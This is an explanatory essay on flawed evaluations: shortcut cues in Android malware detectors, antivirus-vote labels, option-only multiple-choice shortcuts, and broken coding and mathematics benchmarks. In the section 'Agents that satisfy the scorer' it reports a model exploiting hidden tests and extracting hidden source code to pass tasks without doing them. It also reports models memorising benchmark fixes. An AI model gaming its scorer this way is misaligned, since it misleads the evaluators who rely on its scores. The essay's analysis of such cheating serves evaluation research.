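Another test checked whether the network compares an app's displayed name with its package name, by shuffling the displayed names among the harmless apps. Their average score rose from 1.33 to 2.08, so the network does respond to whether the names match. But the median shuffled app stayed below the alarm threshold of 2.41, while the median malware sample scored 3.79. A mismatch between two otherwise ordinary names is usually not enough to raise an alarm, and odd package names probably account for much of the malware's higher score.

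Whether such a cue counts as a shortcut depends on what the detector is claimed to do. Arp and colleagues make this point about spurious correlations in general, and recommend that researchers define a system's objective and then check whether the learned cues fit it. Sung and colleagues want a lightweight filter to select apps for closer inspection. A package name is a legitimate cue for that purpose as long as it keeps working on new apps, but it doesn't support a claim that the detector recognises malicious behaviour.

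Malware that sends premium text messages needs permission to send them, but an attacker can easily change its package name. Sung and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows the method could choose two names that fit together. A name can therefore predict malware well in a test on past samples and fail once attackers have a reason to change it.

### From hospital scans to multiple-choice questions

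*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) collects examples from many fields. One closely resembles the case of the app markets. A network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays did poorly on scans from new hospitals because it had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, partly from a metal marker in the image. Pneumonia rates differed between hospitals, so knowing the hospital helped to predict the diagnosis.

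Language researchers found a similar fault in tests that ask whether one sentence follows from another. Poliak and colleagues showed in 2018 that on several such datasets, a classifier that reads only the second sentence is more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. A more recent example is a language model that answers multiple-choice questions by reading only the options.

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) measured how accurate models can become when trained on the answer options without the questions. Accuracy reached 87% on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of a short text, and 93% on GoldenSwag, a filtered version of HellaSwag. Models that were only prompted, without this training, did worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag. Filtering out the cues that one method detects can evidently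 leave many that another method can use.

Accuracy was 51% on MMMU Pro, which has ten options per question, with neither the question nor the image it refers to. Random guessing would score 10%. If the model guessed at random whenever it had no useful cue, it had one for about 46% of the items:

$$0.46 + 0.54 \times 0.1 \approx 0.51$$

A language model that answers correctly without seeing the question may be relying on a superficial cue. For example, the longest option may often be the correct one, which is a flaw in the test. But a capable model might also use its knowledge to work out what the question probably was, or to notice that three of the options are false statements. These results also don't show that language models ignore the question when they have it.

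*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) tested 12 models on multiple-choice benchmarks, with and without letting them reason at length before answering. Reasoning raised accuracy in 27 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the models saw the questions and answer options, but in only 15 when they saw just the options. Better reasoning therefore doesn't seem to make it much easier for models to score well without the questions. The comparison can't show whether models use shallow cues or sensible inference to choose from the options alone, because additional reasoning may fail to improve either.

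*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flawed multiple-choice items, has three strong models answer each item from the options alone and takes a majority vote. In normal testing, models score much higher on the items they can answer this way, but slightly lower on the items the toolkit classes as containing a shortcut than on the rest. Deleting every item that a model can answer without the question would therefore remove many that are just easy, and make the test harder without necessarily making it more valid.

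### Agents that satisfy the scorer

An AI agent that writes and runs programs can also exploit the test environment. A coding task usually comes with an automatic scorer, such as hidden checks that the finished program must pass. The agent may find the checks or the expected answer and produce an output that passes without doing the task.

METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, ran into this when estimating the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In some attempts, the model's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR counts exploiting a bug in the environment or using a strategy that the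 task forbids as cheating. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

The estimate depends on how METR counts these attempts. Suppose a model attempts a task ten times, with four honest successes, three honest failures and three cheating attempts that satisfy the scorer. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the cheating attempts don't count at all, and 70% if they count as successes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the same three rules gave these time horizons:

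| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

The usual method may underestimate the model, because it might have solved some of the tasks legitimately if it hadn't found a way around them. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide. Counting the attempts as successes measures the ability to pass the scorer by any means. Undetected cheating would still inflate all three figures, and METR considers none of them a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

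METR still judged, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones at software and research tasks. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, although METR says this didn't change METR's conclusions.

Removing a bad cue from the data would not be enough here, because an agent can search for new weaknesses during the test, whereas SIM's features are fixed once training ends. METR also believes that prompts and the task's exact wording affect how often a model cheats. Two laboratories could therefore run the same tasks on the same model and get different scores because of one sentence in the instructions.

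### Tests that expose shortcuts

The easiest way to check for a wrong cue is to test a baseline that lacks the ability being measured. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) uses one that never reads the question and picks the option that was most often correct in training. It scored 28% on 3,842 questions, which is close to chance if most questions have four options, so that cue adds little. The paper also pairs questions with the options of other questions. A model that uses the question should fall to chance on these pairs.

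Arp and colleagues compared a simple rule with Kitsune, a system of neural networks that detects intrusions from 115 features of network traffic. The test data cover 119 minutes of traffic on a small network. An attack begins after 74 minutes, when the harmless traffic seems to stop. A rule that looks only at the number of packets in a ten-second window caught 99.6% of the attack traffic at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 88.2% for Kitsune. The test was therefore too easy to justify Kitsune's complexity. The result doesn't show that the rule would work on a real network, where an attack would probably be a tiny part of the traffic.

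A successful baseline shows that a shortcut exists, but not that a particular detector uses it. To check, researchers can remove the cue and see whether the score drops. Arp and colleagues did this with two systems that identify a program's author, using files from 204 contestants in a programming competition. Many contestants paste the same personal template into every entry, including code they don't need. When the team removed unused code from the test files, accuracy fell by 48%. When they also retrained the systems on files without unused code, accuracy was 6% to 7% below the original level. The systems had relied heavily on the templates, but they could learn other cues that worked nearly as well.

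Reversing the cue is a stricter test. In the Android case, the malware would come from Google's store and the goodware from a Chinese market, after training on the opposite arrangement. (Chow and colleagues have run a market reversal of this kind.) Suppose a detector follows the origin cue for a share $r$ of the apps and has accuracy $a$ on the rest. Its accuracy is then

$$r + (1-r)a \quad \text{with the usual cue}, \qquad (1-r)a \quad \text{with the cue reversed}$$

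and the difference is $r$, the share of decisions that depend on the shortcut. With $r = 0.3$ and $a = 0.85$, accuracy falls from about 90% to 60%. Real reversals are less tidy, because malware from another market differs in more than its origin.

The link between a cue and malware sometimes reverses without anyone manipulating the data. In Tegegn and Rubin's earliest AndroZoo splits, malware was larger than goodware on average, but it was smaller from the split trained on 2014 and 2015 data onwards. This is presumably why app size predicted malware worse than chance in the first three splits and better than chance in the next few.

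Baselines and reversals only work for cues that a researcher already suspects. Explanation methods, which estimate how much each part of the input contributed to a decision, can reveal unexpected ones. In a linear model like Drebin's, the weights show these contributions, and Arp and colleagues used them to find the cue play.google.com. Of the 30 security papers they reviewed, 20% clearly had a problem with spurious correlations. They couldn't tell for others, because nobody had tried to explain the model's decisions.

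Arp and colleagues examined VulDeePecker, a neural network that looks for vulnerabilities in short pieces of program code, by tracing each decision back to individual symbols. Brackets and commas ranked among the most important symbols, though they are common in both safe and vulnerable code. Placeholders for numbers also ranked among the most important, and these often stand for the size of a buffer, a block of memory. In the original data, certain buffer sizes occur almost only in safe code. The team concluded that VulDeePecker relies on combinations of such artifacts.

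That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. VulDeePecker replaces numbers with placeholders before the network receives the code, so the network can't have used the sizes themselves. More convincing evidence comes from a linear model that uses only sequences of three symbols and has one eighteenth as many parameters. It found 96.3% of the vulnerabilities at a false-positive rate of 2.9%, compared with 81.8% for VulDeePecker. Being able to process the whole sequence evidently gave the network no advantage on this dataset.

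Weights in a linear model can mislead too. Training may spread the weight for an app's origin over dozens of strings that often occur together, so that none of them stands out. Deleting play.google.com and retraining might then change little, because the model would shift its weight to other strings associated with Google's store.

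## Wrong labels and broken answer keys

A detector's prediction counts as correct if it matches the app's label in the dataset. For most apps, nobody has checked that label. AndroZoo held more than 8.5 million apps by early 2019, far too many to inspect by hand, so researchers relied on antivirus engines for the labels.

### How votes become labels

VirusTotal runs dozens of engines, from companies such as Kaspersky and Bitdefender, but does not return a single verdict, as *MH-1M* (2025), the description of a dataset of 1.34 million apps, explains. Each engine either names a threat, such as Adware.Leadbolt, or finds nothing. The researcher counts the engines that flag the app, $v$, and compares the count with a label threshold $t$:

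$$\text{label} = \begin{cases} \text{malware} & \text{if } v \ge t \\ \text{grayware} & \text{if } 0 < v < t \\ \text{goodware} & \text{if } v = 0 \end{cases}$$

There is no standard value for $t$. Pendlebury's group chose four, Tegegn and Rubin chose five, and one version of the MH-1M dataset uses eight. *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) found 93 papers that explain how they turned VirusTotal's results into labels, for Android apps and other files. Fifty of them labeled a file malicious if a single engine flagged it. Ten relied on a few engines that their authors considered reputable, but the choices differed. Of the five engines that one paper used, only two were on Drebin's list.

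A low threshold labels harmless apps as malware when a few engines flag them by mistake, and a high one misses malware that few engines recognise. *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020) compared the labels produced by different thresholds with labels assigned by hand, and thresholds between three and six matched best. That supports TESSERACT's choice of four, though one of the two hand-labeled sets contained only ten malicious apps.

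### Engines that share their mistakes

Counting votes works best if the engines make their mistakes independently. Suppose 60 engines each wrongly flag 1% of harmless apps. If their errors are independent, four or more engines will flag only about 0.3% of harmless apps. If six of the engines always return the same verdict, one shared mistake is enough to exceed four votes, and the figure rises to about 1.2%.

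Zhu and colleagues looked for such groups by having 65 engines scan 14,423 Windows programs every day for 396 days. They found five groups, 16 engines in all, whose members gave nearly identical verdicts. In the largest group, of six engines, any two engines' verdict histories matched almost perfectly on about 98% of the files. Shared technology or ownership explains some of the overlap, since ZoneAlarm uses Kaspersky's engine, and AVG and Avast belong to one company.

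Other engines tended to follow. F-Secure and AegisLab, for example, often changed a verdict within a week of another engine making the same change. They may have copied the other engine or reacted to the same new evidence, but in either case a researcher who counts both votes as separate evidence is overconfident. The study covers no Android apps, so the groups may differ in size for Android, although many of the same companies supply the engines.

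### Verdicts that keep changing

Over the 396 days, Zhu and colleagues recorded 2.57 million changes of verdict. More than two thirds were glitches, in which an engine changed its verdict and soon changed it back. About 67% of all changes coincided with an update to the engine. Verdicts changed in every week of the study. Only 9.4% of files had no change of verdict from any engine between day 50 and the end, and these were essentially the files that no engine ever flagged.

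The label that results from counting votes is much more stable than the votes, provided the threshold is neither very low nor very high:

| Engines required for "malicious" | Files whose label changed during the study |
|---|---|
| 1 | 41.6% |
| 2 | 3.1% |
| 40 | 30.2% |
| 50 | 45.0% |

The share of files with unstable labels stayed below 10% for every threshold from 2 to 31. At a threshold of one it was 41.6%, but most of that instability comes from glitches, and removing them reduces the share to 14.3%. Researchers could remove the glitches by scanning each file on three consecutive days, but 104 of the 115 papers in the full review used a single scan. Zhu and colleagues also warn that a stable label can still be wrong. If six engines share a mistake, they can keep a harmless file above the threshold for years.

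Android labels change too, sometimes without any engine changing its verdict. Between July and November 2019, VirusTotal dropped some engines from its reports, including ones that had correctly flagged two of the ten malicious apps in *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection*. *Maat* (2020) describes an app that apparently served as a harmless reference in the Piggybacking dataset. That dataset labels an app as malware if at least one engine flags it, and by that rule the reference app would now be labeled malware too.

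### What leaving out grayware does to the score

Pendlebury and colleagues left grayware, the apps that antivirus engines disagree about, out of TESSERACT to keep the comparison between detectors fair. Grayware made up about 13% of AndroZoo, and counting it as either malware or goodware could have put a detector at a disadvantage if its designers had used a different threshold. That is a good reason to exclude these apps when comparing detectors, but an app store has to judge them anyway.

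Molina-Coronado, Mori and colleagues, in *Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors*, measured how much easier the test becomes without grayware. They trained and tested eight detectors on equal numbers of malware and goodware from 2012 to 2015, raising the label threshold step by step. At a threshold of one, there is no grayware. At seven, the test leaves out every app with one to six flags. (Chow and colleagues have run a threshold experiment too.)

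| Label threshold | Drebin: malware caught | Drebin: goodware flagged | MaMaDroid: malware caught | MaMaDroid: goodware flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 23% | 76% | 20% |
| 2 | 86% | 11% | 88% | 14% |
| 4 | 91% | 13% | 92% | 19% |
| 6 | 92% | 6% | 90% | 8% |
| 7 | 95% | 4% | 93% | 9% |

At a base rate of 10%, Drebin's rates in the first row would give an F1 of 0.39 and those in the last row 0.81, with the same features and training algorithm. This comparison holds the base rate fixed to show only the effect of the change in error rates. A lower threshold would also raise the base rate, because it counts more apps as malware.

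In a second experiment, the detectors trained on clear cases and then classified only grayware. Drebin labeled 70% of the apps with one flag harmless, but only 15% of those with six. Across all grayware, the eight detectors each labeled between 28% and 62% of the apps harmless. The paper gives the average as 35%, although its figures for the individual detectors average 39%. Nobody knows the right answers for these apps, so the percentages are not error rates.

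They do allow an estimate of what a store would see. Suppose that 130 of 1,000 new apps are grayware and that 10% of the other 870 are malware. At the rates Molina-Coronado's group measured with a threshold of seven, Drebin would flag about 83 malware apps, 34 goodware apps and 81 grayware apps. Two out of five alarms would concern apps that the usual test leaves out. The detector's score then depends on what those apps really are:

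| Treatment of grayware | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | 71% | 95% | 0.81 |
| Count it as harmless | 42% | 95% | 0.58 |
| Count it as malware | 83% | 76% | 0.79 |

The estimate is rough because it takes the share of grayware from a dataset with a threshold of four and Drebin's behaviour from one with a threshold of seven. But leaving grayware out gives the highest F1 of the three.

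Molina-Coronado and colleagues also had VirusTotal rescan all 28,800 apps in their collection. Of the 9,600 grayware apps, 27% no longer had any flags and 28% now had at least seven. Only 100 of the 19,200 goodware and malware apps moved from one class to the other. This is the best argument for leaving a gap between the classes, since a later scan seldom reverses the labels on either side of it. But the gap also excludes malware that many engines detected only later. Testing on those apps would show whether a detector can catch malware before many engines do.

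### Malice, or the engines' verdict?

An engine-labeled dataset can be used to test whether a detector can tell if an app is harmful, or if at least $t$ engines flag it. The two labels presumably agree for most apps, and the test score can't show which of them the detector has learned.

Suppose the labels are wrong for a share $e$ of apps, and a detector is right about a share $A$. If the detector's errors have nothing to do with the errors in the labels, its measured accuracy is

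$$A(1-e) + (1-A)e$$

If 5% of the labels are wrong, a detector that is always right scores 95%. A detector that reproduces the antivirus engines' labels, mistakes included, scores 100% and ranks higher, although it is right about only 95% of apps. Random labeling mistakes lower scores, but mistakes that follow a pattern can raise them because a classifier can learn the pattern.

Engines do make systematic mistakes. Zhu's group used the same tools to produce 120 obfuscated variants of four ransomware programs and 80 of two harmless ones. Obfuscation makes code hard to read without changing what it does, and honest companies use it to protect their products. About three quarters of the engines flagged at least some of the harmless variants, and about a quarter flagged more than 70% of them. The engines raised almost no false alarms on 156 harmless programs without obfuscation. Many engines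 evidently treat obfuscation itself as a sign of malware, and some well-known ones, including Microsoft's and Symantec's, were among the most easily misled. A detector trained on such labels would be rewarded for making the same mistake. The obfuscated samples come from only six original programs, all for Windows, so the percentages may not generalise.

Obfuscation also affects Android detectors. Molina-Coronado's group renamed functions, rearranged code and encrypted text in a sample of apps. Drebin then caught 79% of the malware and wrongly flagged 13% of the goodware, compared with 95% and 4% in the ordinary test. These changes don't alter what an app does, so Drebin's classifications must depend on something else as well. The experiment can't show whether Drebin had learned from its labels to treat obfuscation as a sign of malware, or just could no longer read the strings it needs.

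Comparing a detector with labels from another source checks construct validity more directly. *MalRadar* (2022) provides 4,534 Android malware samples from the published reports of ten security companies, whose analysts had studied how each sample behaves. Researchers can use these samples to measure recall without counting votes, but they can't measure false alarms because the collection contains no goodware. The collection also isn't fully independent of the engines, since some security companies that publish such reports supply engines to VirusTotal. Analysts also tend to write about new or unusual malware.

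Labels from antivirus engines also make it impossible to show that a detector is better than the engines, because the test counts any malware that only the detector catches as a false alarm. Drebin's published lead over nine of ten engines is a lead in predicting the combined vote of those same ten.

### When agreement with the engines is enough

A defender of these tests could reply that predicting the engines' verdicts is useful in itself. Their combined vote is the best evidence available for most apps, and analyzing apps by hand is laborious and also leads to mistakes. A store might want a quick estimate of the vote before it sends an app to 60 engines. Since verdicts take about a year to settle, a detector that could predict next year's vote today would be valuable even if it had learned nothing about what makes an app malicious. For this purpose, verdicts that one company copies from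 another are not errors, because they are part of the vote the detector is supposed to predict.

This defence of the narrower claim is sound, but the claim needs a different test from the usual one. The training labels should be those available at the time of training, and the test labels should come from much later. Grayware would also have to be put back in the dataset, since the number of engines that flag a grayware app is no less certain than it is for any other app. The defence does not support claims that a detector finds malware the engines miss or that it could replace them. If stores replaced the engines with detectors trained on the engines' votes, there would soon be no new votes to train on.

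### Coding tests that reject correct programs

Benchmarks for language models usually have an answer key instead of a vote. In SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 problems, the key is a set of automatic tests. Each problem comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects, where a user reported a fault or asked for a feature and a programmer then changed the code. The model receives the user's report and the old code, but not the tests. Some of the tests check the requested change, and others check that everything else still works. The model's code has to pass all of them.

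OpenAI produced this version in 2024 by having experienced programmers review 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, three reviewers to a problem, and removing those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, reports that many unfair problems got through. This audit covered 138 problems that o3, an older OpenAI model, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

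- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests demand details that the description doesn't mention. One test imports a function called get_annotation, so a correct solution that gives the function another name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests check for extra features. One description covers a single fault in a mathematics library, while the tests come from a change that fixed three.
- The remaining 5.1% have other flaws.

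OpenAI picked problems that a model had trouble with, so the 59.4% isn't an error rate for the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, or at least 16% of the 500, even if the other 362 have no flaws. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark independently, had put the error rate at 5% to 10% on its page *SWE-bench Verified*, but now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

If no model could pass those 82 problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, which would leave little room for improvement. But the limit isn't firm, because GPT-5.2, a later model, solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called edit_only that the description doesn't specify, and the model's written reasoning shows that it had learned the name from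 the project's release notes.

OpenAI then used another model to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems. Each could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text word for word in some cases, so all three had seen part of the benchmark in training. This contamination helps a model more when the test is unfair, because a memorized copy of the original fix passes even though a solution to the problem as described would fail. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had gained in six months.

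### Errors in both directions

OpenAI audited only problems that o3 often failed, so it was likely to find tests that reject correct solutions and unlikely to find tests that accept wrong ones. MaMaDroid had the same problem, because it checked the labels of malware its detector had missed but not of malware the detector had caught.

OpenAI's next audit, in July 2026, checked for both kinds of error in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark it had recommended as a replacement. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then examined these tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Software engineers, five per task, reviewed the same 286 and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew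 its recommendation.

Some of the broken tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete solution passes. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Leading models' scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score 70%, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Likely reasons include lax tests, lucky guesses and memory of the original fix.

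Leaving out grayware raises a malware detector's score, and an app store that believes the score will trust the detector too much. Tests that reject correct programs lower a coding model's score, which may lead its developer to underestimate what the model can do. OpenAI uses coding evaluations to decide which safeguards its models need, so a score that is too low can be as harmful as one that is too high. SWE-bench Pro has some errors that raise scores and others that lower them, so adding or subtracting a fixed number of points can't correct its scores.

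### Why the errors surfaced when scores were high

Even a mathematics benchmark written by experts can contain many errors. FrontierMath consists of original problems written and vetted by mathematicians, many of which would take a specialist hours or days to solve. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on the benchmark's main page, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) describes the corrected version of 12 June, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems. According to systems-analysis.ru, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12.

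A wrong answer key normally lowers scores, since a model that finds the true answer is marked wrong. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article on a marketing company's website, reports that the correction generally raised scores and left the rankings broadly intact. We would expect this if the errors affected all models about equally, but the article is a weak source for the claim.

Such errors do little harm while models are weak. Let $b$ be the share of broken problems and $p$ the share of sound problems that a model solves. If it fails every broken problem, the share of its failures that the answer key causes is

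$$\frac{b}{b + (1-b)(1-p)}$$

If 10% of a benchmark's problems are broken, they cause 12% of the failures of a model that solves 20% of the sound problems, and 69% of the failures of a model that solves 95% of them. Anyone who studies a strong model's failures will therefore soon come across the errors. OpenAI points out that stronger models also make the errors easier to find, because they can run the tests and inspect each problem in detail.

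Even a perfect answer key would not establish a benchmark's construct validity, for which nearly half of the articles in Bean and colleagues' review offered no evidence. With flawless tests, SWE-bench Verified would measure how well a model changes 12 Python projects in response to written requests. Programmers at work can ask what a request means, and OpenAI notes that the original requests often led to long discussions. Researchers would still have to compare a high score with other measures of general skill in software engineering to establish that it is evidence of that skill.

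## Why tests that follow the rules still disagree

Android researchers adopted time-ordered splits and a realistic share of malware to make scores comparable across papers. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) show in *Beyond the TESSERACT* that these two rules aren't enough. Their group includes two of the researchers behind TESSERACT. They ran five detectors on two published collections, APIGraph and Transcendent, using the years that both cover, 2014 to 2018. Both collections put apps in time order and contain about 10% malware.

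Besides Drebin and MalScan, they used three neural networks. DeepDrebin uses Drebin's features, RAMDA uses permissions, intents and sensitive API calls, and HCC is the contrastive network with family labels that Alam's group also tested. The figures below are AUT values for F1, averaged over four tests in which a detector trained on apps from one year and classified apps from the next.

| | APIGraph | Transcendent |
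|---|---|---|
| HCC | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Drebin | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| RAMDA | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| MalScan | 0.72 | 0.56 |

Every detector's average is 16 to 20 points higher on APIGraph. The collections differ in several ways that TESSERACT's rules don't cover:

| | APIGraph | Transcendent |
|---|---|---|
| Apps from 2014 to 2018 | 241,611 | 259,230 |
| Date used | First submission to VirusTotal | Time stamp on the dex code |
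| Label threshold | 15 | 4 |
| Main sources of malware | VirusShare (82%), Google's store (10%) | Google's store (49%), Anzhi (38%), AppChina (11%) |
| Main source of goodware | Google's store (over 99%) | Google's store (95%) |

Chow and colleagues describe both collections as consistent with the advice of Arp's group. That seems generous to APIGraph, because its malware and goodware come from different sources, a mismatch Arp's group warned about. APIGraph follows the rules on time and proportion, but not every rule researchers knew by 2022.

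### Four dates for one app

An app can have at least four dates: the time stamp on its code, the day it appeared in Google's store, the day AndroZoo downloaded it and the day VirusTotal first received it. The date researchers use affects which apps enter a collection and how they are ordered. Attackers can easily change the time stamp, and Android's development tools have removed it by default since 2016.

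Chow and colleagues rebuilt Transcendent six times, using time stamps and keeping the number of malware samples per month fixed. They drew three versions from the apps AndroZoo held when the original was compiled, and three from those it held in May 2025. In the 2025 versions, more of the malware dated 2017 and 2018 belonged to families already present in the training year, 2014. Two researchers can therefore follow the same procedure for the same years and get different malware if they collect it at different times.

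They attribute this to old malware resurfacing years later, which their industrial partners say happens. But an app can also reach AndroZoo late because the archive's crawler missed it at first, so the experiment doesn't show how much old malware was still circulating.

They also compared dates for 430,000 apps published in Google's store between 2021 and 2023. Let $A$ be the apps published in a given month and $B$ the apps that another service dates to that month. Their measure of agreement is the cosine similarity:

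$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{\sqrt{|A|\,|B|}}$$

If $A$ and $B$ are equally large, this is the share of apps they have in common. For malware from 2022, it averaged 0.67 for AndroZoo's download dates and 0.14 for VirusTotal's. A constant delay can't explain VirusTotal's low figure, because even after an alignment that allows for delays, VirusTotal's dates for malware from 2022 and 2023 matched the store's dates barely better than random dates did.

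Chow and colleagues recommend using the date an app was published in the store. This suits a detector that screens new submissions, because old malware uploaded again is new to the store. Their experiments on dates measure how the collections change, but not the resulting change in a detector's F1.

### Lucky years

A time-ordered test still requires a choice of training and test years. These are the AUT values on Transcendent for four of the detectors:

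| Training year | Test year | Drebin | DeepDrebin | MalScan | RAMDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 2015 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| 2015 | 2016 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| 2016 | 2017 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| 2017 | 2018 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.74 |

A paper that tested only on 2018 could have presented MalScan as the best of the five detectors. In the other three tests, MalScan trails Drebin by 10 to 33 points. Chow and colleagues call this effect temporal luck. (Tegegn and Rubin's averages, which ranged from 65% to 93% across periods, probably reflect the same thing.)

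Their remedy is to move the training and test periods forward step by step and report the mean and standard deviation of the resulting AUT values. For $k$ pairs of periods, the averaged AUT, or A-AUT, is the pair $(\mu, \sigma)$:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{AUT}_i, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} (\mathrm{AUT}_i - \mu)^2}$$

On Transcendent, Drebin has a mean of 0.72 and a standard deviation of 0.06, compared with 0.70 and 0.10 for DeepDrebin and 0.56 and 0.16 for MalScan. MalScan's success in 2018 was therefore unusual.

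Chow and colleagues conclude that Drebin does slightly better on average than DeepDrebin, but four test years are too few to tell which is better. Drebin's lead in those years was 2, 1, 8 and −2 points, which averages about two points with a standard error of about two points. One-year test windows also don't measure how detectors perform in the second year after training, although the method allows longer test periods.

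### Swapping the markets

To test the effect of an app's origin, Chow and colleagues gathered 15,000 harmless and 15,000 malicious apps from Google's store, and the same number of each from other markets. Each detector trained on 20,000 apps, half of them malware, and classified 5,000 others, of which 10% were malware. Each period had too few apps for time-ordered splits, so the F1 scores, which are averages over three samples, are probably too high in absolute terms.

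| Training apps | Test apps | Drebin | MalScan | HCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's store | Google's store | 0.776 | 0.841 | 0.813 |
| Other markets | Other markets | 0.658 | 0.614 | 0.782 |
| Google's store | Other markets | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.261 |
| Other markets | Google's store | 0.415 | 0.416 | 0.348 |
| Goodware from Google, malware from elsewhere | Same arrangement | 0.899 | 0.814 | 0.936 |
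| Goodware from Google, malware from elsewhere | Reverse arrangement | 0.082 | 0.080 | 0.076 |

Drebin's F1 is 0.899 when malware and goodware come from separate markets. When the test swaps the markets, its F1 falls to 0.082, below the 0.18 that a detector would get by flagging every app. An F1 of 0.082 means that Drebin caught at most 43% of the malware, and it could have caught that much only by also flagging all the goodware.

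Some of that drop comes from the unfamiliarity of the markets rather than reliance on an app's origin. Drebin had never trained on malware from Google's store or goodware from other markets, and the third and fourth rows show that unfamiliar markets are hard even when both classes come from the same one. But scores on the reversed test are much lower than in those rows, which suggests that the link between origin and label misled the detectors. MalScan seems to have gained least from the mismatch, since it did slightly better when all the apps came from Google's store.

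The failure on unfamiliar markets is largely avoidable. When trained on an even mix of markets in both classes, Drebin scored 0.740 on Google's store and 0.659 on the others, close to its scores when trained on each alone. Chow and colleagues recommend using the same mix of markets in both classes and reporting a separate score for each market.

### Which cause explains the gap?

Chow and colleagues also rebuilt both collections with different label thresholds. On the APIGraph version, lowering the threshold from 15 to 4 reduced HCC's AUT from 0.84 to 0.83, and lowering it to 2 reduced AUT to 0.77. The effect was larger in the last 18 months, when AUT fell from 0.84 to 0.68 at a threshold of 2. On the Transcendent version, raising the threshold from 4 to 15 increased AUT from 0.46 to 0.50.

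Giving the two collections the same threshold changes the score by only one to four points, while HCC's averages differ by 19. Size can't explain much either, because the collections are almost equally large. Both cover the same years, and the gap persists after averaging, so a lucky choice of year is unlikely to explain it. The remaining causes are the apps' sources and their dates. Chow and colleagues don't divide the gap among the five causes, but the market experiment suggests that the sources are the main one. Rebuilding APIGraph with both classes from a single market would test this directly.

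They recommend a threshold of 2 because it excludes fewer apps. A threshold of 4 excludes more than 56% of the AndroZoo apps with at least one flag. But in earlier work, thresholds from 3 to 6 agreed best with hand-assigned labels, so including more of the real population may mean accepting more wrong labels.

### How many apps, and how much malware?

Researchers seldom say why a collection has the size it has. Chow and colleagues started from DADA, an existing method that calculates the smallest sample needed to estimate the characteristics of a population. To estimate a share $p$ within a margin of error $e$, the textbook formula for a large population is

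$$n = \frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{e^2}$$

where $z$ depends on the confidence level. A margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence requires about 9,600 apps. DADA raises the requirement because it covers several characteristics at once, such as file size and year.

DADA gave about 26,700 harmless apps and only 206 malware samples when applied to apps in Google's store from 2021 to 2023. No detector learned much from so little malware, and the best A-AUT was 0.11. Chow and colleagues therefore calculated the sample size for each class separately, which gave 19,645 malware samples. They then added nine harmless apps for every malware sample, for 196,450 apps in total, and called the procedure STAS. On the resulting dataset, Drebin scored 0.43 and HCC scored 0.46. One dataset drawn this way became Hypercube, and Herzog's group used a version of it that runs to 2024.

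Repeated STAS samples gave almost identical scores, so their size seems adequate for reproducible results, but they may still be unrepresentative in some respects. Chow and colleagues admit that rare malware families may be missing, and the nine-to-one ratio of benign apps to malware is an assumption carried over from TESSERACT. They acknowledge that malware doesn't make up 10% of AndroZoo every month and that the figure may be out of date, but they keep it for consistency and "for lack of a better source".

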